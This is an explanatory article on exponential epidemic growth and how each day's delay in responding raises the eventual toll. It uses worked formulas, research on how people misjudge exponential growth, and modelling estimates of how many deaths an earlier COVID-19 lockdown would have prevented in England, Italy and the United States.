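# Exponentially growing hazards and the cost of each day's delay in responding

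## Growth rates, doubling times and delay

On 16 March 2020 the British government advised everyone to avoid unnecessary contact with other people to slow the spread of COVID-19. On 23 March it ordered people to stay at home. Much of the later argument about the pandemic in England concerns how many people died because the order came on the 23rd instead of the 16th.

In Johnson's *PM statement on coronavirus* (2020), given on 16 March, the prime minister, Boris Johnson, advised any household in which someone had a fever or a new continuous cough to stay at home for fourteen days. He advised everyone else to stop non-essential contact and travel, work from home where they could, and avoid pubs, clubs and theatres. On 23 March, in the *Prime Ministers statement on coronavirus (COVID-19)* (2020), he instructed people to leave home only to shop for necessities, exercise once a day, deal with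 a medical need, care for someone vulnerable, or travel to work that they could not do from home. Shops selling non-essential goods had to close, and the police could issue fines. Both announcements were of distancing measures, which are actions other than drugs or vaccines that reduce contact between people. Only the second was of a lockdown, which is a legal order to stay at home with most gathering places closed.

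On the 16th, Johnson asked, "Why now, why not earlier, or later?" and answered that such disruptive measures should come when they would do most to slow the disease. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* rejects his timing, citing modelling in which locking down a week earlier leads to about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July 2020. Whether a figure that large is plausible depends on how fast the epidemic was growing that week.

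### A small outbreak, day by day

Suppose a town has 40 cases of a disease on a Monday, 80 on the Thursday and 160 on the Sunday. The example comes from Freiberger (2023), in *The doubling time of a disease*. If the growth is steady, the days in between look like this:

| Day | Cases | Increase on the day before |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 40 | |
| Tuesday | 50 | 10 |
| Wednesday | 63 | 13 |
| Thursday | 80 | 17 |
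| Friday | 101 | 21 |
| Saturday | 127 | 26 |
| Sunday | 160 | 33 |

Each day's count is about 26% larger than the last. Because that percentage applies to an ever larger number, the daily increase grows from 10 cases on Tuesday to 33 on Sunday. At this rate, the town in the table would have 5,120 cases after three weeks, compared with about 310 if it added 13 cases every day.

A quantity grows exponentially when it increases in proportion to its present size. Epidemics grow this way early on because each infected person can infect others, who infect others in turn. In *Modelling that shaped the early COVID-19 pandemic response in the UK*, Brooks-Pollock, Danon and colleagues (2021) write that the implications for disease control can be counterintuitive, because adding and multiplying come more naturally than exponentials to anyone handling real data.

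The growth rate, written r, is the proportional increase of a quantity per day, compounded continuously, so that the quantity multiplies by e^r each day (e is a constant, about 2.718). In the town r is about 0.23, a little below the 26% daily rise, because new cases start producing cases of their own before the day is over. The gap matters only when growth is fast. In *The growth rate of COVID-19*, from the online mathematics magazine Plus, an r of 0.01 means a rise of about 1% a day, while an r of 0.35 means a rise of 42%.

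The doubling time, T, is the time a growing quantity takes to double, and most people find it easier to picture than the growth rate, r. It equals ln 2 (about 0.693) divided by r and stays constant during exponential growth, however large the numbers become. Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues (2021) point out in *Challenges in control of COVID-19* that if cases double every three days, a country that manages the extreme feat of doubling its hospital capacity gains only three more days before its hospitals are full.

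The Royal Society's review *Reproduction number (R) and growth rate (r) of the COVID-19 epidemic* (2020) gives a doubling time of three to four days for the British epidemic before the lockdown. At 3.5 days, r is about 0.2 a day and infections quadruple in a week. Johnson had told the public on 16 March that cases could double every five or six days, which would multiply them by 2.2 to 2.6 in a week. In *Has Boris Johnson moved fast enough to suppress coronavirus outbreak?*, the political journalist Robert Peston (2020) described his surprise when the minister Michael Gove announced a doubling time of three to four days on 27 March, after the lockdown had begun. The official figure at the start of the disputed week therefore put seven days of growth at little more than half its probable size.

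### Reproduction number, lag and counterfactual

News coverage in 2020 focused mostly on a different measure, the reproduction number R, which is the average number of people one infected person infects. An epidemic grows when R is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1. The UK Health Security Agency's *The R value and growth rate* (2022) explains that when R is between 1.0 and 1.2, ten infected people infect between ten and twelve others.

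R does not measure how quickly a disease spreads. Two diseases can both have an R of 2 while one takes days to pass from the first person to the next two and the other takes years. The Royal Society compares HIV, which has an R of around 2 in some populations, with influenza, which has an R of around 1.3. Influenza spreads through a population far faster because the gap between one infection and the next is days, rather than the months or years it is for HIV. R is therefore useful for deciding how strong a response must be. At an R of 2, for example, a response has to prevent half of all transmission just to hold cases level. Deciding how soon to respond depends on the growth rate, r.

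An epidemic can also grow faster than it shrinks. Brooks-Pollock and colleagues analysed a proposal to relax the rules over Christmas 2020, assuming an R of 2 without distancing and the 0.8 or so that the country had achieved under lockdown. Because 2 is five times as far above 1 as 0.8 is below it, each day of relaxation would take five days of lockdown to undo.

How alarmed to be about an epidemic depends as much on the number of people already infected as on the growth rate. In August and September 2020, R in Britain was perhaps 1.2 to 1.5 for weeks, but cases rose only slowly because there were so few to begin with. In December R was generally lower, but hospital admissions were becoming unmanageable.

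These quantities can be measured only after a lag, which is the time between an event, such as infection, and its appearance in the figures, such as a recorded death. Someone who catches the disease takes days to feel ill, longer to need a hospital bed, and longer again to die. The UK Health Security Agency warned that its estimates of R and the growth rate described transmission two to three weeks earlier. Confirmed cases appear sooner than deaths, but Pellis and colleagues found that they too typically showed no effect from a new measure for at least nine days. At a three-day doubling time, cases grow eightfold in nine days.

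Hospital figures available on 16 March reflected infections from around the start of the month, when the epidemic was much smaller. By 23 March it was still too early to tell from case counts whether the advice of 16 March was working. Ministers who wanted to judge the milder measures before imposing harsher ones would have had to wait longer, while infections were possibly doubling twice a week.

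A counterfactual estimate is a calculation of what would have happened if one thing, here the date of the response, had been different. Typically a modeller fits a model of the epidemic to the recorded deaths, moves the lockdown a week earlier, and runs the model again. The result for England in March 2020 cannot be checked against observation, because the earlier lockdown never happened.

It is harder to isolate the effect of the lockdown itself. Contreras, Dönges and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanics of Pandemics*, note that governments often introduce several measures close together, and that people also change their behaviour on their own as the danger grows. They compare the problem to the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's argument that past behaviour is a poor guide to the effects of a new policy because the policy changes the behaviour. If a model attributes to the lockdown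 a fall in contacts that fear had already caused, it will tend to overstate how many lives an earlier lockdown would have saved.

### Three shapes of hazard

An epidemic grows because infected people infect others, and it keeps growing until something such as distancing or a vaccine stops it. Without these, it grows until the virus runs short of people to infect. The Royal Society estimates that this requires roughly 60% of the population to be immune at an R of 2.5, the value recorded early on in Wuhan. Almost nobody is immune to a new disease at the start, so the epidemic can grow for a long time before immunity slows it, and each day of waiting during that time makes the hazard bigger.

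An asteroid on course to hit the Earth is a fixed-date hazard, meaning that its arrival time and size do not depend on when people respond. Its orbit determines the day and place of impact, and its mass and speed determine the force. Delay still matters because it makes the response harder. A tiny change in the asteroid's speed (delta-v) made decades ahead has time to add up to a wide miss, but the same change made in the last few weeks does not. Early on, an extra day may make almost no difference, and astronomers may even gain from it if they use the time to measure the orbit more precisely. Near the end, an extra day can remove the last chance to deflect the asteroid.

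The capability of artificial intelligence (AI) systems also looks exponential on some measures, such as the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that an AI system completes half the time. But human investment drives this growth. Companies buy more chips, hire more researchers and pay for larger training runs, and if they stopped, most of the growth would presumably stop too, whereas a virus spreads without such investment. The growth resembles infection more closely to the extent that AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors. The link between growth and harm is also much looser for AI. Twice as many infections lead to roughly twice as many deaths, at least while hospitals can cope, but nobody has a comparable rule for how much more danger, if any, comes with a doubled time horizon.

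### Avertable loss

The value of responding on a given day depends on the avertable loss, which is the part of the total harm that a response begun that day could still prevent. Suppose a disease kills 1% of the people it infects, 100,000 people have caught it by Monday, and that total doubles every three days. Suppose also, unrealistically, that the government can halt all new infections the moment it acts. If it acts on Monday, about 1,000 of the people already infected will die. If it acts on Thursday, about 2,000 will die, and if it waits until Sunday, about 4,000. The first three-day delay therefore reduces the avertable loss by about 1,000 deaths, and the second reduces it by another 2,000.

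The claim examined here is that a response to a hazard that grows until something stops it loses value with each day of delay. Contreras and colleagues state this more exactly for the early phase of an epidemic. A delay of a given length raises the number of infections by the same percentage whenever it occurs, so a later delay adds more infections.

This fits badly with Johnson's idea of a right moment, since the claim, read plainly, means the right moment is always the earliest one available. His speech did contain one decent argument for waiting. He delayed for a few days the request that people with the most serious health conditions shield themselves, avoiding nearly all contact for around twelve weeks, because he wanted those weeks to coincide with the peak. Waiting makes sense for a measure that shelters particular people and that they can only bear for so long, but much less sense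 for one that lowers the growth rate across the whole population, because that changes how high the peak will be.

The claim also depends on three assumptions that may be false for a particular epidemic. The first is that the response is strong enough to bring R below 1. Contreras and colleagues warn that a weaker response mainly delays the wave. The second is that the epidemic is still growing at its old rate when the response arrives, although frightened people may already have slowed it. The third is that the benefit lasts. If a government lifts its measures while most people are still susceptible, the epidemic can rebound, and some of the deaths that early action seemed to have prevented will happen a few months later.

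## How a day's delay multiplies the loss

Let I(t) be the number of people who catch a disease on day t, the day the response begins. Suppose daily infections grow at rate r until then and shrink at rate s afterwards.

To count everyone who caught the disease before day t, start with I(t) and work backwards, adding slightly fewer people for each earlier day. The sum comes to about I(t)/r. If r is 0.2 a day, that is five days' worth of infections at the final level. Infections after day t form the same kind of sum running forwards, and they come to about I(t)/s. So:

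total infections ≈ I(t) × (1/r + 1/s)

Suppose there are 10,000 new infections on the day of the response, with r at 0.2 and s at 0.05. Infections were doubling every three and a half days and now halve every fourteen. About 50,000 people catch the disease before the response and another 200,000 catch it afterwards, because infections decline so slowly.

This model is crude. When a lockdown cuts contacts overnight, daily infections drop at once instead of declining gradually from their peak, so 200,000 is probably too high. But a better model of the decline would change only the part in brackets. The total would still be proportional to e^(rt), so each further day of waiting would multiply it by e^r. *Joint Analysis of the Epidemic Evolution and Human Mobility* (Steinegger, Granell and colleagues, 2023) found the same with a more detailed model of Spain's first wave, fitted to hospital admissions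 and deaths. If the whole response comes one doubling time later, infections, admissions and deaths all double.

### The share that earlier action avoids

Acting d days earlier divides the total by e^(rd), which is the same as 2^(d/T), where T is the doubling time. The share of infections avoided is therefore:

share avoided = 1 − 2^(−d/T)

| Doubling time | 1 day earlier | 7 days earlier | 14 days earlier |
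|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 21% | 80% | 96% |
| 5 days | 13% | 62% | 86% |
| 7 days | 9% | 50% | 75% |
| 14 days | 5% | 29% | 50% |

If the disease kills the same proportion of the people it infects on either date, these are also the shares of deaths avoided.

The formula can be used without knowing the size of the epidemic or its rate of decline, s, which are both hard to measure during an outbreak. It assumes that the response would have worked equally well on the earlier date, but people may not obey a lockdown as strictly before they have seen full hospitals on television.

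The first week of earlier action prevents more infections than the second. If infections double every three days, acting a week earlier prevents 80% of them, and acting another week earlier prevents 80% of the remaining 20%, or 16% of the original total.

### The same percentage, a growing number

Each day of delay increases total infections by the same percentage, so each day adds more infections than the day before. These two facts are easy to confuse.

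In the example above, the total is 250,000 if the response comes on time. One day's delay raises it by 22%, or 55,000 people, to about 305,000. After six days' delay the total is about 830,000, and a seventh day raises it by another 22%, or 184,000 people, to just over a million.

A day lost early in an outbreak raises the final total by the same percentage as a day lost later. Suppose officials lose one day because a laboratory is slow to confirm the first 50 cases, and another much later because ministers argue while there are 50,000. Each lost day delays the response by one day, so each multiplies the final total by 1.22. The early delay looks harmless only because so few people were ill at the time.

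Each day of a short delay adds r times the total number of infections, or I(t) × (1 + r/s). With r four times s, as here, each person infected during the delay is matched by four more infections in the longer decline that follows. Counting only the people infected during the delay therefore captures a fifth of the extra infections.

Percentages can also mislead because they depend on which total they are measured against. If a day's delay raises the total from 250,000 people to 305,000, the increase is 22% of the earlier total, but acting a day sooner avoids 18% of the later one. Both percentages describe the same 55,000 people. The difference is small over a single day, but over a week the increase is 306% and the share avoided is 75%.

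### The time needed to undo a delay

After d extra days of growth at rate r, daily infections are e^(rd) times as high. Measures that shrink them at rate s then take d × r/s days to bring them back to the earlier level. In the example, r/s is 4, so it takes four weeks of measures to reverse the growth from a one-week delay.

In the simplest models the ratio r/s equals (R − 1) divided by (1 − R′), where R′ is the reproduction number under the measures. The figure of five days of lockdown for each day of relaxation at Christmas 2020 came from this formula. If R is 3, each day of growth takes ten days to undo when the measures bring R down to 0.8, and five days when stricter measures bring it down to 0.6.

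Delay therefore adds days of restriction if a government keeps its measures until infections fall to a particular level. If it starts a week late with r/s at 4, the measures last 28 days longer and end 35 days later than they would have. Delay does spare people days of restriction if the end date is fixed, for example by the arrival of a vaccine.

A government that is late could also try to make up the time with tougher measures. Contreras and colleagues explain that this gets increasingly hard because measures overlap. Once schools close, many parents stay at home to look after their children, so an order to work from home removes fewer contacts than it would have alone. Each added measure therefore reduces R by less, and the researchers argue that early action can often avoid the need for the strongest packages.

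### Counting in generations

Contreras and colleagues derive the cost of delay in generations instead of days. A generation here is the average time between a person's infection and the infections that person causes, which Steinegger and colleagues took to be 5.2 days for COVID-19 in early 2020. If each infected person infects R others, each generation is R times as large as the last, and a response that comes k generations late faces an outbreak R^k times as large:

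| R | 1 generation late | 2 generations late | 3 generations late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | ×1.5 | ×2.3 | ×3.4 |
| 2.0 | ×2 | ×4 | ×8 |
| 2.5 | ×2.5 | ×6.3 | ×15.6 |
| 3.0 | ×3 | ×9 | ×27 |

For COVID-19, three generations take a little over two weeks. Even at an R of 1.5, a delay of that length more than triples the outbreak.

They then repeat the derivation with the standard textbook model, SIR, which divides a population into susceptible, infectious and recovered people. In that model, one generation of delay multiplies infections by e^(R−1), which is 2.7 instead of 2 when R is 2, and 7.4 instead of 3 when R is 3. The two methods agree only when R is close to 1. They differ because people in the SIR model can infect others as soon as they catch the disease, so some second-generation infections occur before the first generation is complete.

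The table is more accurate for COVID-19. Steinegger and colleagues assumed that generation times averaged 5.2 days with a standard deviation of 1.7 days, which means that few people passed the virus on very quickly. Under that assumption, an R of 2 multiplies infections by about 2.05 in one generation.

Contreras and colleagues write in the appendix that a delay of one generation adds 63% to the cases present at the time of the intervention if R is 2, and 86% if R is 3. These percentages are the shares of the later cases that acting one generation sooner would have avoided. The increases given by their formula are much larger. At an R of 2, 100 cases become 272, a rise of 172%, and the extra 172 cases are 63% of the 272. At an R of 3, 100 cases become 739, a rise of 639%, and the extra 639 cases are 86% of the 739. Reading 63% as the increase would understate it by a factor of nearly three.

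### Why the visible toll misleads

All these formulas start from I(t), the number of infections on the day of the response, which nobody can see. People tend to act in response to the deaths they see.

Steinegger and colleagues used an average of 5.2 days from infection to first symptoms and a median of 11 days from symptoms to death, with a quarter of deaths taking more than 17 days. Hospitals and registrars then need time to report a death, so a three-week gap between infection and recorded death is normal. At a doubling time of 3.6 days, infections double nearly six times in those three weeks, a 57-fold increase.

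In Spain's first wave, about 1.2% of infected people died, according to the official count. One recorded death a day therefore suggests about 85 infections a day three weeks earlier. By the time officials see that death figure, infections have grown 57-fold, to about 4,800 a day.

That calculation assumes every death comes exactly three weeks after infection, which exaggerates the gap. While an epidemic is growing, quick deaths are overrepresented in each day's toll, because those people were infected more recently, when infections were more numerous. With the spread of times that Steinegger and colleagues used, and no reporting delay, daily infections are about 13 times the number inferred from the day's deaths. One death a day then means about 1,100 new infections a day. The true multiple in early 2020 probably lay between 13 and 57, depending on how promptly each country recorded its deaths.

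Official counts also miss deaths. Spain recorded about 28,000 COVID-19 deaths in the first wave, but deaths exceeded the usual level for the season by around 50,000.

A lag in the figures does as much harm as any other delay of the same length. Suppose a government has decided to act once the epidemic reaches a certain size. If better testing lets it detect that size a week sooner, it acts a week sooner and, at a doubling time of 3.6 days, avoids 74% of the infections. Contreras and colleagues therefore want health authorities to watch for signs that appear before human cases, including viruses in waste water and disease in animals. They concede that such signals are noisy and that repeated false alarms could use up the public trust that an early response depends on.

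The figures remain misleading after the response begins. With a fixed three-week lag from infection to death and a 3.6-day doubling time, a country that locks down when it is recording one death a day will see daily deaths rise to about 57 before they fall, even if the lockdown stops growth immediately. Spain locked down on 15 March 2020, but case numbers were still rising towards the end of the month, so the authorities halted all non-essential economic activity from 28 March to 12 April. In Steinegger and colleagues' fitted model, the reproduction number had already reached its low lockdown level by about 15 to 17 March.

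If a government acts early enough, few people in its country will know anyone who is ill, and Contreras and colleagues warn that the public may take this as proof that the government overreacted.

### How people judge exponential growth

Prompt and accurate figures are not enough if people misread what the figures imply. Psychologists have studied this error, called exponential growth bias, since the 1970s. In 1975 Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria asked people to continue exponential series by intuition. According to Teichman and Zamir's (2022) summary, 90% of participants gave answers below half the correct value, and two-thirds answered below a tenth of it.

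Timmers and Wagenaar (1977), in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, give the example of an index that stands at 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in five successive years. Five years later it should reach 22,026, which most readers find hard to believe. Timmers and Wagenaar also note that in the 1975 answers, most people continued a series of numbers as if its growth rate were about a fifth of the true one, and a graph as if the rate were about a twenty-fifth. If the index grew at a fifth of its true rate over those last five years, it would reach only about 400.

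Someone who made the same error about an epidemic would think infections double every 17.5 days when they double every 3.5 days. They would expect a week's delay to account for 24% of the eventual infections, when the true share is 75%.

More data does not seem to help people extrapolate exponential growth (Wagenaar and Timmers, 1978, *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*). People correctly extend a series by a constant factor, but the factor they use is too small. The error also seems to be specific to curves. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, tested 521 people on scatterplots and found that they extended straight-line trends accurately but underestimated exponential ones when the points were noisy, as daily case counts in a real outbreak always are.

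People predict exponential growth much better when the series is inverted so that it shrinks. Timmers and Wagenaar gave 35 students series that shrank exponentially, with 30 seconds for each problem. About a quarter of those who had to predict a later value answered correctly, and those who had to predict when the series would reach a given level did better still. For an epidemic, the equivalent would be to report how many people there are for each infected person. A fall from 1,000 to 500 to 250 is easier to project forward than a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% to 0.4%.

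The most direct evidence on COVID-19 comes from Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*. They ran three online experiments with Americans in the second half of March 2020, when US cases were doubling about every three days.

In the first study, participants estimated the total number of US cases on each of the five days from 17 to 21 March. Their guesses were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and on average they underestimated the growth by 45.7%. Conservatives underestimated it more than liberals did, but they also guessed higher numbers for the first three days, so they were not simply playing down the epidemic.

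In the second experiment, half the participants first read a short warning that many people wrongly imagine steady growth and that US cases were doubling every three days. Their estimates were closer to the real curve than the other half's, and they expressed more support for social distancing.

In the third, all participants learned the current number of cases and the three-day doubling time, then predicted the number 15 days later. Half made the prediction in one go. The other half worked towards it in three-day steps, and their final predictions were 173% higher. They also gave more support to distancing and lockdown. Both halves had the same facts, so the difference came from having to do the doubling one step at a time.

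The effect on estimates is convincing. The evidence for an effect on opinion is weaker, because the result was statistically significant in both experiments but not by a wide margin, and the researchers measured stated support, not behavior. Earlier studies had mostly found the bias very hard to correct. Lammers and colleagues suggest that people were readier to learn because the threat was personal and constantly in the news. *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti-Corona Measures* (2021), a German study with political science students, repeated the approach and also concluded that teaching people about exponential growth can raise support for distancing measures.

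None of these experiments tested ministers or their advisers. The British government's error in mid-March 2020, when it used a doubling time of five or six days, came at least partly from poor data. The bias probably matters more for whether the public will accept restrictions while the numbers still look small.

### When susceptible people run out

Exponential growth needs a steady supply of people to infect, and each infection reduces that supply. The supply can run low locally well before it does nationally. Once a virus has infected everyone in a household, it can spread further only through their contacts outside it, and Contreras and colleagues note that tight clusters of family, friends and coworkers slow an epidemic in this way.

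A small departure from exponential growth can make a large difference to case numbers within weeks. *Is it growing exponentially fast?* (2016) simulates outbreaks in which daily new cases are proportional to the running total raised to the power 0.96, rather than to the total itself. Starting from one case with a growth rate of 0.4 a day, such an outbreak reaches about 4,500 cases after 25 days, while a truly exponential one reaches about 22,000. By then the slower outbreak's growth rate has fallen to 0.29 a day, so using its initial rate to estimate the loss from waiting on day 25 would give too high a figure.

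In the long run, every epidemic's growth curve bends much further than this. Schonger and Sele (2021) observe in *Intuition and exponential growth* that exponential processes run up against a limited capacity, and that a logistic curve may describe them better over long periods. This S-shaped curve starts out almost exponential, rises most steeply at its midpoint and then flattens. The table below follows a logistic epidemic that would eventually infect a million people, with an initial growth rate of 0.2 a day. It assumes that the response stops all new infections at once.

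| Infected so far | Extra infections from one more day | Increase on the total so far |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 20% |
| 100,000 | 18,000 | 18% |
| 500,000 | 50,000 | 10% |
| 900,000 | 18,000 | 2% |
| 990,000 | 2,000 | 0.2% |

The percentage falls with each row of the table. The number of extra infections rises until half of the eventual million have caught the disease, then falls towards zero. A day's delay adds 2,000 infections in both the top and bottom rows. In the top row, 990,000 infections can still be prevented and the loss is only beginning to grow, while in the bottom row a response can prevent at most 10,000.

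If the response takes weeks to bring infections down, the loss from a day's delay peaks earlier, before daily infections do. It also peaks earlier if a few people have far more contacts than everyone else, because those people tend to catch the disease first and then stop spreading it.

In the spring of 2020, too few people in European countries had been infected for immunity to slow the epidemic much. A national antibody survey found that about 5% of people in Spain had been infected by the end of April. Immunity on that scale lowers R by about 5%, so if Spain had lifted every restriction and people had gone back to their old habits, infections would have grown almost as fast as they had in February.

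## Estimates of what an earlier COVID-19 response would have saved

Modellers have simulated the spring of 2020 in England, Italy and the United States with the response starting a week earlier. They estimate that this would have avoided between 44% and 74% of deaths. Under the share-avoided formula, 44% corresponds to a doubling time of about eight days and 74% to one of under four days. Estimates for England alone include both 47% and 74%, so much of the spread must come from how the modellers set up their calculations.

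### The main simulations

In *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*, Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021) modelled each of England's seven National Health Service regions separately. Their model groups people by age and stage of infection and treats care homes separately from the rest of the population. They fitted it to daily deaths, hospital admissions, bed occupancy, test results and antibody surveys of blood donors. They then reran it with different dates for the national lockdown and counted deaths up to 1 July 2020.

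With the actual dates, the model estimates 48,600 deaths. It estimates 25,600 deaths if lockdown had started a week earlier (95% credible interval 15,900 to 38,400) and 132,800 if it had started a week later (91,900 to 180,700). A 95% credible interval is the range that, according to the model, has a 95% chance of containing the true value.

The same study estimated that easing the lockdown two weeks later would have prevented about 8,300 deaths by 2 December (1,100 to 14,100). Easing it two weeks earlier would have led to about 9,400 more deaths, though the interval is wide enough to include a small reduction. Starting the lockdown a week earlier would therefore have prevented about 3,300 deaths for each day gained, compared with about 600 for each day added by easing it two weeks later.

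Arnold, Gilthorpe and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, avoided this kind of model because its results depend on assumptions about the virus that are hard to check. They took the number of people in England who tested positive each day in hospitals and public health laboratories between 3 March and 1 June 2020, and looked for when the growth rate changed. Daily cases grew by about 21% a day until 20–23 March and by about 6% a day until 3–7 April, then fell by about 4% a day.

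They attributed the first slowdown to the distancing advice, dated to 17 March, its first full day, and the second to the lockdown, dated to 24 March. They allowed up to 21 days for each measure to affect the figures. Then they moved both changes in growth a week earlier and simulated the epidemic 100,000 times, with random variation in each day's growth. On average, cases by 1 June fell by 74%, from 158,339 to 40,947. With both measures two weeks earlier, cases fell by 93%.

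The death estimates come from multiplying cases by the proportion of confirmed cases that had ended in death. By this method, responding a week earlier would have prevented about 34,000 deaths, 21,000 of them in hospital.

The best-known American estimate comes from Pei, Kandula and Shaman, who modelled 3,142 US counties and linked them using data on commuting and other travel. They used reported cases and deaths to estimate how transmission changed across the country between 15 March and 3 May. They then simulated the same changes starting a week earlier and estimated cases and deaths up to 3 May.

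Their first preprint, in May 2020, put the reduction at 62% of reported cases and 55% of reported deaths, according to the Alliance for Pandemic Preparedness' *Differential Effects of Intervention Timing on COVID-19 Spread in the United States* (2020). A revised preprint, which Arnold and colleagues cite, lowered these to 57% and 54%. The 54% reduction, with an interval of 44% to 64%, is about 35,000 deaths. If the measures had come two weeks earlier, both reductions would have been 89%.

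*Excess Deaths and Hospital Admissions for COVID-19 Due to a Late Implementation* (Palladino, Bollon and colleagues, 2020) estimates that if Italy had locked down on 2 March instead of 9 March, it would have had 60% fewer cases (55% to 64%) and 44% fewer deaths (38% to 50%) by 3 May. That is about 12,800 fewer deaths. At the peak, 2,300 people would have been in intensive care instead of 4,068. Palladino and colleagues fitted a regression to the national count of new cases from 24 February to 3 May, assuming that the lockdown took two weeks to affect that count. Until then, cases grew at a rate, r, of 0.14 a day, doubling every five days. They then fed the case numbers for the earlier lockdown into a model of hospital care.

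| Study | Country | What moved | Counted to | Change in deaths (95% interval) | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knock and colleagues | England | Lockdown and earlier advice, a week earlier | 1 July 2020 | 47% fewer (21% to 67%) | 7.6 days |
| Knock and colleagues | England | Lockdown, a week later | 1 July 2020 | 173% more (89% to 272%) | 4.8 days |
| Arnold and colleagues | England | Lockdown and earlier advice, a week earlier | 1 June 2020 | 74% fewer (68% to 81%) | 3.6 days |
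| Pei, Kandula and Shaman (revised preprint) | United States | All measures, a week earlier | 3 May 2020 | 54% fewer (44% to 64%) | 6.2 days |
| Palladino and colleagues | Italy | Lockdown, a week earlier | 3 May 2020 | 44% fewer (38% to 50%) | 8.3 days |

The bracketed percentages for the English studies are approximate because they come from comparing the published intervals with the modelled number of deaths. The last column is the doubling time at which the share-avoided formula would give the same result.

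The Italian estimate has the narrowest interval in the table, but it isn't necessarily the most reliable. Its interval reflects the scatter of the daily figures around the fitted curve, whereas the much wider English interval of 21% to 67% also includes uncertainty about the virus and how people mix.

### What a single day was worth

Dividing the deaths from a week's delay by seven understates the deaths from the last day, when the epidemic is largest. The doubling times implied by the estimates give a better figure. Acting one day sooner in England would have avoided about 4,300 deaths based on Knock and colleagues' estimate for an earlier lockdown, and about 8,000 based on Arnold and colleagues'.

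The epidemic's actual growth rate helps to choose between them. *Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson* (2023), written for the UK Covid-19 Inquiry by the epidemiologist who led the Imperial team, describes that week's debate. On 20 March the government's modelling committee put the doubling time at three to five days. Ferguson estimated about four, and others thought it might be as short as three.

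If infections were doubling every four days, responding a week earlier would avoid 70% of them, and if they were doubling every five days, it would avoid 62%. Arnold and colleagues' estimate of 74% is close to these figures. They cite two similar earlier estimates for the whole United Kingdom. Dagpunar estimated 72% fewer deaths, which implies doubling every 3.8 days, and Dropkin estimated about 30,000 fewer deaths by 9 June. Imperial's estimate of 47%, which Ferguson co-authored, looks low by comparison.

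The growth in confirmed cases may overstate the growth in infections, though. Ferguson points out that countries that expand testing find more cases even if the number of infections stays the same, and England was expanding its testing rapidly from 9 March. Arnold and colleagues used only hospital and public laboratory tests because they judged that the criteria and capacity for those had stayed fairly stable. But the expansion overlapped with the period of fast growth, from 3 March to about 20 March, on which they based their 21% figure.

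The two halves of the Imperial result also imply different doubling times, 7.6 days for a lockdown a week earlier and 4.8 for one a week later, whereas steady growth would give the same figure for both. Immunity can't explain the difference, because more people would already have been immune by the time of a later lockdown, which would have made the extra week less harmful. But the intervals are wide, and any doubling time between about 4.3 and 7.6 days is compatible with both, so the mismatch may mean very little. Ferguson's figure of four days is just below that range.

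The effect of each day's delay also varied within England. In the Imperial model, locking down a week later raises deaths by 117% in London and by 248% in the North East and Yorkshire, compounding at 12% and 20% a day. The researchers attach very large uncertainty to these regional figures, but a smaller increase in London makes sense because its epidemic had started about two weeks before most of the country's, so fewer people there would have been left to infect by the time of a late lockdown.

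The review *Transmission dynamics model and the coronavirus disease 2019 epidemic* describes a simulation of China by Yang and colleagues in which the epidemic reaches 40,991 cases by the end of April 2020 if control measures start five days earlier and 351,874 if they start five days later. Over that ten-day range, the number of cases grows 8.6-fold, which is equivalent to doubling with every 3.2 days of delay.

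Dehning and colleagues simulated strict distancing in Germany starting on 16 March 2020, five days earlier, or five days later. According to the review, each five-day shift changed total cases at least threefold. In their paper, *Inferring change points in the spread of COVID-19*, infected people pass on the virus at a rate of 0.41 a day and recover at a rate of 0.12. Cases therefore grow at a rate of 0.29 a day, doubling every 2.4 days and increasing about fourfold in five.

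### Lockdown alone, or everything

Moving every measure a week earlier saves more than moving only the lockdown, because it removes a week of unrestricted growth rather than a week in which milder measures have already slowed the epidemic.

Arnold and colleagues moved both the advice and the lockdown earlier by a week, which removes a week when cases were growing by 21% a day. Seven days of growth at that rate multiply cases by 3.8, so removing them would avoid an estimated 74% of cases.

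If the advice stays on 17 March and only the lockdown moves a week earlier, cases still grow by 21% a day until about 20 to 23 March. The 6% phase is then a week shorter, and the decline starts a week sooner. Total cases by 1 June fall by 33% to 43%, depending on which of the best-fitting dates is used. Roughly half of the reported saving therefore comes from giving the advice earlier. If people were already keeping apart voluntarily, even the smaller figure overstates the effect of the earlier lockdown.

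The Imperial team's paper describes its scenario only as locking down a week earlier. Ferguson has since confirmed that the model also moved the advice earlier, which became important when the Inquiry used the result.

The Italian study moved only the national lockdown earlier, but its estimate is closer to the effect of moving the whole response. Its regression has one growth rate before the lockdown takes effect and another afterwards, with no slower phase in between, so the week it removes is a week of growth at the full 0.14 a day. The regression also attributes to the lockdown any slowing after 23 March that came from closures in particular towns or from frightened people staying in.

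### Deaths in care homes

Another likely cause of the gap between the two English estimates is that Arnold and colleagues assumed deaths would fall by the same percentage as cases. They doubt this themselves for deaths outside hospital, because they think England had at least two epidemics at the time, one in the general population and another in care homes. The care home epidemic spread through shortages of protective equipment and transfers of patients out of hospitals, and a stay-at-home order does little to prevent either.

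The Imperial team estimated that care homes accounted for about 28% of COVID-19 deaths in England up to 1 August. Infections among residents kept rising after the lockdown began, peaking on 31 March in London and as late as 20 April in the East of England. Deaths in care homes peaked on average 13 days after deaths in hospitals. When the team halved contact between residents and the outside population in the model, care home deaths changed little. Staff and residents can't avoid close contact, so once the virus is inside a home it spreads regardless of the rules on visits.

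An earlier lockdown would have left fewer infected people to carry the virus into care homes, but deaths there would probably not have fallen in proportion. If earlier measures had prevented only the 21,000 hospital deaths in Arnold and colleagues' calculation, total deaths would have fallen by about 45%, almost the same as Imperial's 47%. Some care home deaths would presumably have been avoided too, so the true figure for Arnold and colleagues' scenario should lie between 45% and 74%.

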